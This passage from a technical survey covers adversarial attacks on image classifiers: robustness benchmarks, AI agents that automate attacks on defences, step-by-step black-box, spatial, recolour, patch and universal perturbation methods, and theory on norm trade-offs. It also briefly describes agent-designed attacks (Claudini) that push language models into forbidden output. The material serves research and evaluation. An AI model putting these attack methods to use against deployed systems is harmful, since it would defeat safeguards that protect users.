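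A standard model at the bottom of the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 44.04% robust accuracy, and later work, much of it using extra or synthetic training images, has added about 30 points. The best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images when an attacker may change each colour value by up to eight levels.

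Attacks succeed more often on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026 was 42.66%. On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the best entries in Bunzel's comparison reach about 64%. One of the strongest, at 62.12%, also uses MeanSparse. That figure was measured with AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack might well lower it.

### AI agents as attackers

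Since 2025, researchers have been directly testing the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which an AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must produce adversarial examples within a stated L∞ budget. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code, and most of the implementations they tried wouldn't run. The final set has 51 working implementations from research projects, plus 24 defences that a teaching course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

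Their agent follows the same stages as a human attacker. It gets the defended model to run, makes it differentiable, takes one FGSM step to check that the gradient is useful, and then extends this to a multi-step attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model, the agent got 31 of the 51 research implementations to run, made 22 differentiable, took a useful FGSM step on 13 and broke 11. Most of the failures came before the multi-step attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the language models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Gradient masking also caused failures. On one defence, the agent got past an operation without a derivative by making up a gradient, the sum of the input pixels, that was unrelated to the loss. On others, it took steps along a masked gradient and never worked out why they failed.

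Results improved within months. In the July 2025 ICML version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that a group of agents together broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the teaching ones. The best result they give for a single model on the research code is 30%, from Claude Opus 4, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models are almost level on the teaching set, at 79% and 75%, so performance on teaching code is a poor guide to performance on research code. Language models have become much better programmers since then, so 37% should be read as a lower bound on what they can break now.

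AI agents have also begun to design attack algorithms, though the published case concerns language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of white-box attacks and let them propose, test and revise new ones without human help. The resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 earlier methods at getting language models to produce forbidden or attacker-chosen output. The agents did much worse without the library, so they were largely recombining and improving known ideas. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly broken 13 image defences using only well-known techniques.

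Automated testing can also repeat the old mistake of relying on a one-step attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) has AI agents audit medical machine-learning models, with FGSM as the main gradient-based test. A model that fails this test is vulnerable, but passing doesn't show that a model is robust, because its gradient may just be useless to a one-step attack like FGSM.

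## Attacks without gradients and attacks outside the norm budget

An attacker who can only send images to a model and read its output has no gradient to follow, but can still alter an image, see how the output changes, and keep the alterations that help. Most such attacks use perturbations within the usual L∞ and L2 budgets. Attackers can also rotate, warp or recolour an image, or cover part of it, and Lp norms are a poor measure of how different these changes make the image look.

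### Searching with class scores: Square Attack

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, needs the model's class scores and nothing else. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search, which means trying a random change and keeping it only if it improves the result. For an L∞ budget of ε, the attack runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, choose at random whether to add or subtract ε.
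2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε, again at random.
3. Send the image to the model and compute the margin loss from the scores. Keep the new square if the loss has risen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Stop if the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient attack shortens its steps. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, they start at about 50 by 50 and end at 3 by 3. At every step, nearly every colour value sits at one end of its allowed range, so the attack uses almost the whole budget.

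Squares work well because many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which compute their first features from small square windows of pixels. For a given number of pixels, a square contains more complete windows than any other shape, so changing a square can alter these features the most. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. The attack took 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent random signs, and 73 when it changed the same number of pixels grouped into squares, with one sign per colour channel.

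They then attacked three standard ImageNet models on 1,000 images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Model | Failures, L∞ budget 0.05 | Median queries | Failures, L2 budget 5 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 24 | 7.1% | 385 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 11 | 0.7% | 170 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 1 | 0.8% | 109 |

A median of one query means the starting stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. The L∞ budget is generous, though, since it allows changes of almost 13 levels out of 255, compared with four for RobustBench on ImageNet. The L2 budget is much tighter, since a full L∞ perturbation of 0.05 on a 224 by 224 image has an L2 length of about 19.

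Gradient masking does not protect against this search. Mądry and colleagues' hardened MNIST network had seemed fairly accurate under L2 changes of up to 4.5, although it was trained only against L∞ changes. At an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random restarts left it with 36.0% accuracy, and Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced this to 2.4% with a single run of Square Attack. Most of the network's apparent L2 robustness was therefore due to the weakness of the gradient search used to test it.

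### Searching with labels alone

If the model returns only a label, most small changes to a correctly classified image produce no visible response. The attacker cannot tell whether a change has brought the image closer to a boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoided the problem by working backwards. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original:

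1. Draw random noise until the model gives it a label other than the original image's. For a targeted attack, start from any image that the model puts in the target class.
2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and query the label.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if the model still gets it wrong.
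4. Adjust the lengths of both steps and repeat, until the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to zero.

If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of the random steps will stay on the wrong side of it, so when far fewer do, the attack shortens the step.

The attacker starts with a misclassified image, so the useful measures are how close the image gets to the original and how many passes through the model that takes. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final perturbations had a median squared L2 size about a third larger than DeepFool's and less than half of Carlini–Wagner's. It needed about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes and Carlini–Wagner needed about 16,000 of each. An attacker who only wants a change too faint to notice can stop far sooner. In one targeted run, people could clearly see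 a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the model still labelled the image a dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, on which FGSM fails completely. The Boundary Attack's median perturbation was about 8% longer on the distilled MNIST network than on the ordinary one, and about 50% longer on CIFAR-10. Distillation may have moved the CIFAR-10 boundaries a little further away, but it protected the networks far less than FGSM's failure suggested.

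The Boundary Attack discards every step that leads back to the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those failures to estimate a gradient. Each round has three stages:

1. **Find the boundary.** Run a binary search on the line between the current misclassified image and the original, testing the midpoint each time and keeping the half that contains the boundary.
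2. **Estimate the direction.** From the boundary point, try about 100 tiny random perturbations and query the label for each. Average their directions, counting a direction as positive if it gave a wrong label and as negative if it gave the correct one.
3. **Jump.** Move along the averaged direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the result.

The average works because a tiny step from the boundary lands on the wrong side roughly when it points partly along the gradient of the margin. Reversing the directions that land on the correct side makes all the sampled directions lean the same way along the gradient, while their other components mostly cancel. The number of samples per round grows slowly, so later estimates are more accurate.

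The table gives the median L2 distance from the original for untargeted attacks on standard ResNets.

| Queries per image | CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Boundary Attack | ImageNet, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump finds adversarial examples well within the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. Its L∞ version succeeds within 8/255 on around 70% of the images after 1,000 queries, a rate that the Boundary Attack reaches only after 20,000. Targeted attacks need many more queries. On ImageNet, their median distance is still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

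Query counts matter because a service can limit or charge for requests, and its operator might notice many nearly identical images. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests a minute on Google's image-recognition service at the time. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes and 1.2 million take about 11 hours. These query counts are from 2019 or earlier and probably overstate what an attacker needs now. *ADBA* (2024), for instance, introduces a label-only attack that saves queries by comparing two candidate directions at one estimated boundary distance, without measuring the exact distance along each. The attack outperformed four leading label-only methods on six ImageNet models.

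### A one-pixel shift

All the attacks so far keep the Lp norm of the perturbation small, on the assumption that a small change in pixel values preserves an image's appearance. But an image can also look almost the same after a very large change in pixel values.

If a 32 by 32 image of vertical black and white stripes, each four pixels wide, is shifted one pixel to the right, a person would still see the same stripes and might not notice the shift. But at every edge between two stripes, a column of pixels switches between black and white. There are eight such columns, counting the one at the border where the pattern continues, and each has 32 pixels with three colour values. The shift therefore changes 768 values by the full range of 1, and its L2 norm is √768, or about 27.7, which is about 55 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

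Replacing the stripes with a uniform grey moves all 3,072 values by 0.5 and also has an L2 length of about 27.7. A barely visible shift and erasing the picture are therefore the same size in the L2 norm. If the stripes are one pixel wide, the shift inverts every pixel and has an L2 length of about 55.4, the largest possible distance between two images of this size. The same shift has a length of zero on a plain grey image.

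No single L2 budget suits these cases, because one large enough to include the shifted stripes would also let the attacker erase the image. Researchers who study such changes instead limit the quantity the attacker controls directly, such as an angle, a displacement or a change of colour.

### Rotation and translation

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker choose only three numbers: an angle of rotation about the centre, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. They limited the angle to ±30° and each shift to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. A person would easily notice a 30° rotation but still name the same object, so the limits preserve the correct label but aren't meant to hide the change.

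The loss has a gradient with respect to the three numbers, because interpolation between neighbouring pixels makes the rotated image change smoothly. The attacker can therefore run projected gradient descent on them, but this is less effective than trying random combinations. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with 92.6% clean accuracy, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy to 62.7%. Trying ten random combinations and keeping the most damaging lowered it to 20.1%, and trying every combination on a grid of 775 lowered it to 2.8%. On ImageNet, the same three attacks lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 63.1%, 47.8% and 31.4%.

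Exhaustive search finds adversarial rotations and shifts more reliably than gradient methods do, the reverse of the usual result for Lp attacks. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. Exhaustive search is practical because the attacker chooses only three numbers: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. The attacker needs only the model's label for each of the 775 transformed images, which takes far fewer queries than HopSkipJump usually does.

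To test whether cut-off corners caused part of the damage, the researchers padded the images with black borders so that rotation removed nothing, and trained networks on them. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. A single random rotation and shift, with no search, lowered the original CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 60.9%, so this weakness can cause errors without an attacker.

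### Smooth displacement of pixels

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, an attack that gives each pixel its own small displacement instead of moving all the pixels by one rule, as a rotation does. For every position in the new image, the attacker chooses a horizontal and a vertical offset that determine where in the original to take the colour from. If the offsets are fractions of a pixel, the attack blends the four nearest pixels. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.6, an offset of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. A movement too small to see has then changed the pixel by about 25 levels, three times the usual L∞ budget.

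StAdv has no fixed budget. Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, it minimises a margin loss plus a penalty, but its penalty measures how unevenly the pixels move. The penalty sums the lengths of the differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements, so it is zero when the whole image moves by the same amount and grows as neighbouring pixels move apart. Xiao and colleagues weighted the penalty at 0.05 and solved the problem with L-BFGS. The method requires the input gradient, so the attacker needs the full model.

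On two standard CIFAR-10 networks, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 99.6% and 98.8% of images. The displacements were largest near the edges of objects, as expected, since moving pixels within a flat area hardly changes the image. To test whether people could spot the changes, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 participants pairs of larger photographs for two seconds, with each pair made up of an original and its altered version. Participants picked the altered one as more realistic in 47.0% of 2,740 judgements, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

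Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, later built a version called Elastic with a true budget, which caps each offset before a blurring step smooths the field. *STBA* (2024) describes an attack that displaces only the fine detail of an image and estimates the gradient from queries, so the attacker no longer needs the weights.

### Recolouring

In ReColorAdv, the attack from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), the attacker chooses a function that maps each colour to another and applies it to the whole image without moving any pixels. Pixels that share a colour before the attack still share one afterwards, so outlines and shading survive. The attacker can therefore make larger changes than usual without spoiling the image.

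The attack defines the function on a grid of colours, 25 points along each of the red, green and blue axes, and interpolates between them. It bounds how far a colour can move along each axis, usually by 0.1, or about 25 levels. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image moved that far, the perturbation would be 11 times the usual L2 budget. A second term penalises functions that move similar colours in different directions. For example, if greens become lighter, yellow-greens should too. The attacker then optimises the grid values using a form of projected gradient descent with a margin loss, which again requires the full model.

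The recolouring attack ReColorAdv reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9%. A version that measures colour in CIELUV, where distances roughly match the differences people see, reduced it to 3.0%. Accuracy still fell to 4.1% when images were converted to greyscale before classification, because the attack can also change brightness. An ordinary L∞ attack at 8/255 reduced the standard network's accuracy to 0.0%, so recolouring is no stronger against an unhardened model. Recolouring matters because it can produce images that an L∞ attack cannot.

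Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining the two attacks can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose an attacker may darken a greyscale image by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. Two pixels of value 0.8 can both be darkened to 0.72, and one can then be raised to 0.75. Darkening alone cannot produce this pair because it keeps equal pixels equal, and pixel changes alone cannot because both values are more than 0.03 away from 0.8.

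### Changes to JPEG coefficients

A JPEG file stores an image as coefficients for small blocks, usually 8 by 8 pixels. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern, from a uniform tone to a fine ripple, and adding up the patterns restores the block. The JPEG attack of Kang and colleagues perturbs these coefficients. It converts the image to the JPEG colour system, computes the coefficients, and uses projected gradient descent to find the most harmful change within an L∞ budget. It then rounds the coefficients, as JPEG compression does, and converts them back to pixels. The attack uses a differentiable approximation of JPEG to compute gradients despite the rounding.

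The budget limits the largest change to any one coefficient rather than to any one pixel. Changing one coefficient alters pixels across the whole block in a fixed pattern, so the result doesn't look like ordinary L∞ noise, even though both attacks use the same norm and the same kind of optimisation. An L∞ budget is therefore well defined only if the researcher states which numbers it applies to.

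Budgets measured in coefficients, offsets and colour values have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues matched them by how hard the attacks were to resist. For each attack, they trained models against it at a range of strengths and recorded the best accuracy any of these models reached at each test strength. They then picked the six strengths at which these accuracies came closest to a reference set for L∞ attacks. This makes the attacks roughly comparable for a model trained against them, but it doesn't make them equally noticeable to a person. At the top of the range, the changes are clearly visible.

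### Visible patches

A patch attack limits where the change may occur and leaves the colours there free. Let m be a mask that is 1 inside a small region and 0 elsewhere, and let p be the content of the patch. Then:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The multiplication is done separately for each pixel. As *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains, the patch replaces the pixels under it, whereas ordinary attacks add noise to them. To make a patch that works in many settings, the attacker repeatedly places it on different images, at different positions and angles, and adjusts its content to make the target class more likely on average. This is expectation over transformation again, with random placement instead of a random defence. The attacker can also print the patch, which must then work under varying light and viewing angles.

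*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) confined the patch to 2% of the image and kept it off the main object. A single patch still made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label with very high success rates on arbitrary images and at arbitrary positions. On a 224 by 224 image, 2% is a square of about 32 by 32 pixels. Changing every colour value in that square by half its range would give a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 27, more than five times the L2 budget in the Square Attack tests. An L0 budget describes a patch better, but it also lets the attacker scatter the changed pixels anywhere in the image.

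Patch attackers don't need the gradient either. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used random search on class scores to find patches of 20 by 20 pixels, which cover 0.8% of a 224 by 224 image. They report very high untargeted success rates for these patches and for frames two pixels wide around the border. Recent defences address more than one patch at a time, such as the one *Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes for vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and process the tiles together.

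### One perturbation for many images

A LaVAN patch works on many images, and a faint perturbation can do the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single δ within an Lp budget that changes the model's label on most natural images. Their algorithm builds δ up gradually:

1. Start with δ = 0 and a set of sample images.
2. Take the next image and add δ to it. If the label has already changed, move on.
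3. If it has not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label, and add it to δ.
4. Project δ back into the budget and continue with the next image. Go through the set repeatedly until δ changes the label on a large enough share of it.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images and an L∞ budget of 10 levels on the 0–255 scale. The resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six standard networks was attacked. With an L2 budget of 2,000 on the same scale, or about 7.8 on the 0–1 scale, the range was 82.0% to 90.3%. Each budget is about 4% of the typical size of an image under the same norm. The percentages count every changed label, including those on images that the network had already misclassified, so they are not error rates.

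A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed more than 30% of labels on one network. Networks assigned most of the altered images to a few dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images, so one direction can push many different images into them. They also continued training one network on images with universal perturbations added. A new perturbation made for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%.

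Computing δ requires the full model and some sample images, though the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* also describes methods that need few images or none. Anyone can then add δ to an image without querying the model or doing further computation, so it is well suited to attacks built on a source model.

### Comparing the families

Results for different attacks often rest on different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and how much relevant data the attacker starts with. Some papers had compared a new attack with older ones that assumed less knowledge. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same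 knowledge, and the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

They also examined models that return scores for only the few most likely classes. The best attack they could build for this setting did worse than existing attacks that use the label alone. The result reflects how little researchers have studied this setting. It doesn't show that such models are safer, because an attacker can always ignore the scores and use only the label.

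Even when attacks assume the same knowledge of the model, papers measure their success differently. Square Attack reports a failure rate at a fixed budget, while HopSkipJump reports the median distance after a given number of queries. The budgets below come from the main experiments and are not equally strict.

| Family | What the attacker needs | What is limited | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
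| FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD | full model | Lp size of the pixel change | CIFAR-10: L∞ 8/255 or L2 0.5; ImageNet: L∞ 4/255 |
| DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner | full model | nothing fixed; the attack minimises the Lp size | none |
| Square Attack | class scores | L∞ or L2 size | ImageNet: L∞ 0.05 or L2 5, with 10,000 queries |
| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | labels and a misclassified starting image | number of queries; the attack minimises the L2 or L∞ size | 1,000 to 25,000 queries for HopSkipJump |
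| Rotation and translation | labels | angle and shift | 30° and about 10% of the image size |
| Smooth displacement (StAdv) | full model; queries in later versions | unevenness of the movement, through a penalty | penalty weight 0.05, no fixed limit |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | full model | movement of each colour, with a smoothness penalty | 0.1 per channel in RGB |
| JPEG coefficients | full model | largest change to a coefficient | six strengths matched to L∞ attacks |
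| Patch | full model or class scores | area of the changed region | 2% of the image, or 20 × 20 pixels of 224 × 224 |
| Universal perturbation | full model and sample images to build it; nothing to apply it | Lp size of one shared δ | ImageNet: L∞ 10/255 or L2 of about 7.8 |

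## Theory: why an unhardened model is open to many attacks

For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label has an exact formula in every Lp norm. The formula shows how one set of weights can be easy to attack in several norms at once, and how protecting a classifier against attacks in one norm can weaken it against attacks in another.

### The dual-norm formula

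A two-class linear classifier gives an image x the score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class. If a correctly classified image has a positive score m, then m is its margin. The margin here is positive when the classifier is right, whereas the margin loss of the Carlini–Wagner attack has the opposite sign.

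A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker needs w·δ to reach −m. How far the score can fall depends on the norm that limits δ:

- With an L∞ budget of ε, the best attack is the sign step, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ε‖w‖₁.
- With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker moves directly against w, and the score falls by ε‖w‖₂.
- With an L1 budget of ε, the attacker spends everything on the pixel with the largest weight, and the score falls by ε‖w‖∞.

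These are cases of Hölder's inequality, which states that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. For any w, some δ reaches this limit. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. Setting the largest possible fall equal to m gives:

smallest ‖δ‖p that flips the label = m / ‖w‖q

The L2 case is the step DeepFool takes in each round. The formula does not require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, so the true distance can be larger.

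Two classifiers each have a margin of 0.5 on images of 100 pixels. The spread-out classifier gives every pixel a weight of 0.1. The single-pixel classifier gives one pixel a weight of 0.5 and ignores the rest.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of the weights, spread-out | Flips at | Dual norm of the weights, single-pixel | Flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
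| L1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

L∞ hardening tends to move a model from the spread-out weights toward the single pixel. Going all the way multiplies the L∞ distance by 20 and doubles the L2 distance, but cuts the L1 distance to a fifth. Losing the hardening reverses all three changes. The L2 gain depends on the numbers chosen, since a single weight of 1 would leave the L2 distance at 0.5. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) similarly finds that in linear models, sparse weights help against L∞ attacks, while dense weights can be nearly optimal against L2 attacks under some assumptions about the data.

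Which classifier is vulnerable to more types of attack therefore depends on the budgets. With budgets of 0.1 in L∞, 0.75 in L2 and 2 in L1, the spread-out classifier fails in L∞ and L2, and the single-pixel classifier fails only in L1. If the L2 budget drops to 0.4, each classifier fails in only one norm.

### What hardening does to the weights

An L∞ attacker with budget ε reduces every margin of a linear classifier with weights w by ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training of logistic regression is equivalent to ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from each margin. Suppose a pixel differs from its neutral value by μ on average, in the direction of the correct class. A weight of size v on that pixel adds vμ to the average margin, and the attack subtracts vε. If μ is smaller than ε, the weight reduces the average margin under attack, so adversarial training pushes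 it towards zero.

Without adversarial training, a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images under L∞ changes of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that, as expected, a deep network's weights became much more localised after adversarial training.

The same rule favours spread-out weights when the attack is limited in L1 norm. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this on filters for spam and for malware in PDF files, where an attacker wants to alter as few words or keywords as possible. Of the linear classifiers they trained with different penalties on the weights, the one with an L∞ penalty, which evens out the weights, lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. A defender against L∞ attacks would instead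 want an L1 penalty, which favours sparse weights.

A model that has learned the correct weights can still be open to attack. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) considers a linear rule for predicting a number, with s weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If s is 100 and a model has recovered the rule exactly, an attack of size r adds 10,000r² to the expected squared error when size is measured in L∞, 100r² in L2 and r² in L1.

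### From weights to gradients

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the formula to deep networks by replacing the weights with the input gradient. For a small budget ε, an Lp attack raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The approximation is exact only for vanishingly small changes, but its predictions closely matched their experimental results.

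To compare norms, they chose budgets that allow the same typical change per pixel. For d pixels, an L∞ budget of ε then corresponds to an L2 budget of ε√d and an L1 budget of εd. At these budgets, a gradient spread evenly over the pixels makes a network about equally vulnerable in every norm. The spread-out classifier is an example. Changing each of the 100 pixels by 0.05 breaks it, and the size of that single perturbation gives the classifier's distance in each norm: 0.05 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 5 in L1.

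This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect an unhardened model to fail against several Lp attacks, though the usual CIFAR-10 budgets for L2 and L1 are much smaller than this scaling would give.

Standard networks start out with such gradients because developers usually choose random initial weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the signal's strength steady from layer to layer. An L∞ attacker can make d terms of this size add up, so the total effect grows in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that many common designs show this growth before training. In their experiments, it persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but faded as they penalised large gradients more strongly.

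Training against one norm also gave some protection against others. The two-classifier example does not show this because hardening there mainly concentrates the weights. Hardening can also shrink the whole gradient, which lowers every dual norm. Concentration helps against L∞ attacks but can hurt against L1 attacks, while shrinkage helps against both. The formula does not determine which effect is larger in a real network.

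### Robust and non-robust features

The formula takes the weights as given. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small statistical model to explain why ordinary training would produce vulnerable weights. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

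If d is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, the average of the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. For 99% accuracy, the mean must lie 2.33 standard deviations from zero, so η must be about 0.042. A single weak feature would then predict the label correctly only 51.7% of the time.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.084, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label. The shift is only about a twelfth of the standard deviation of one weak feature, but it moves each mean from ηy to −ηy and reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99% to 1%. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because the attacker can move that feature only from 1 to 0.916.

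This conflict applies to every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean error rate e has a robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p) against this attack, or 19e when p is 95%. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The reason is that 5% of clean examples have a misleading strong feature. To classify these correctly, a model has to rely on the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. The attacker creates this conflict in almost every example, so the model relies on the weak features and gets the wrong answer. More training data would not help, because the conflict is a property of the data distribution.

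Tsipras and colleagues prove that the training method affects the robustness of a linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both measures, for any L∞ attack budget below 1. The proof requires η to be at least 4/√d and p to be at most 97.5%.

Linear classifiers trained on MNIST behaved similarly. The standard one put weight even on pixels barely related to the label, while the hardened one did not. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier.

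Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined this distinction in general terms in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature is any function that converts an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if its value multiplied by the label y is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally. Networks trained on images relabelled to match only their non-robust features still do well on ordinary photographs.

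Ilyas and colleagues tested whether removing non-robust features from the data makes ordinary training more robust. They altered CIFAR-10 training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by a hardened network remained informative. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 0.0%, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 70.9%. The data therefore account for part of the vulnerability, but filtering them recovered less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

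The effect of L2 hardening on a classifier can also be derived in a model with two normally distributed classes. Suppose one feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, giving weights of 1 and 40. Hardening acts as if the variances were larger. For one moderate setting of the formula, the weights become 0.84 and 0.85, so the classifier still uses the second feature, which a small change can reverse, but no longer weights it far more heavily than the first.

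### When robustness to one attack excludes another

Whether a feature is robust depends on the attack. In the example with 3,072 weak features, an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the strong feature from 1 to −1. The same attacker can lower the sum of the weak features, typically about 129, by only 2.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under L∞ changes of 0.084 | Under L1 changes of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
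| Average of the weak features | 99% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 0% |

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that every classifier faces this choice in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. With an L∞ budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2, the average of the two robust error rates is at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The theorem covers non-linear classifiers, but it assumes two equally common classes, a single strong feature and independent, normally distributed weak features, with budgets just large enough to reverse each kind of feature.

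The proof compares two altered examples. An L∞ attacker takes an example of class +1 and reverses its weak features. An L1 attacker takes an example of class −1 and reverses its strong feature. Both altered examples combine a strong feature typical of class +1 with weak features typical of class −1, and their distributions are identical. Any label the classifier assigns is therefore right for one and wrong for the other. Its accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100%, and a better attack can only lower the total.

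Tramèr and Boneh extended the argument to rotations and translations by placing the features on a grid. The attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, where it is hard to find among the weak ones. The classifier's error, averaged over L∞ attacks and rotation-translation attacks, is then at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Translations of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

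### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To see whether real networks face the same trade-off, Tramèr and Boneh trained some networks against a single attack type each and others against several. In the combined training shown here, the network learned from whichever attack raised the loss most on each image. The figures are the percentages of 1,000 MNIST test images classified correctly under the strongest of several attacks in each norm.

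| Training on MNIST | Clean | L∞, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Against L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| Against L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| Against all three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

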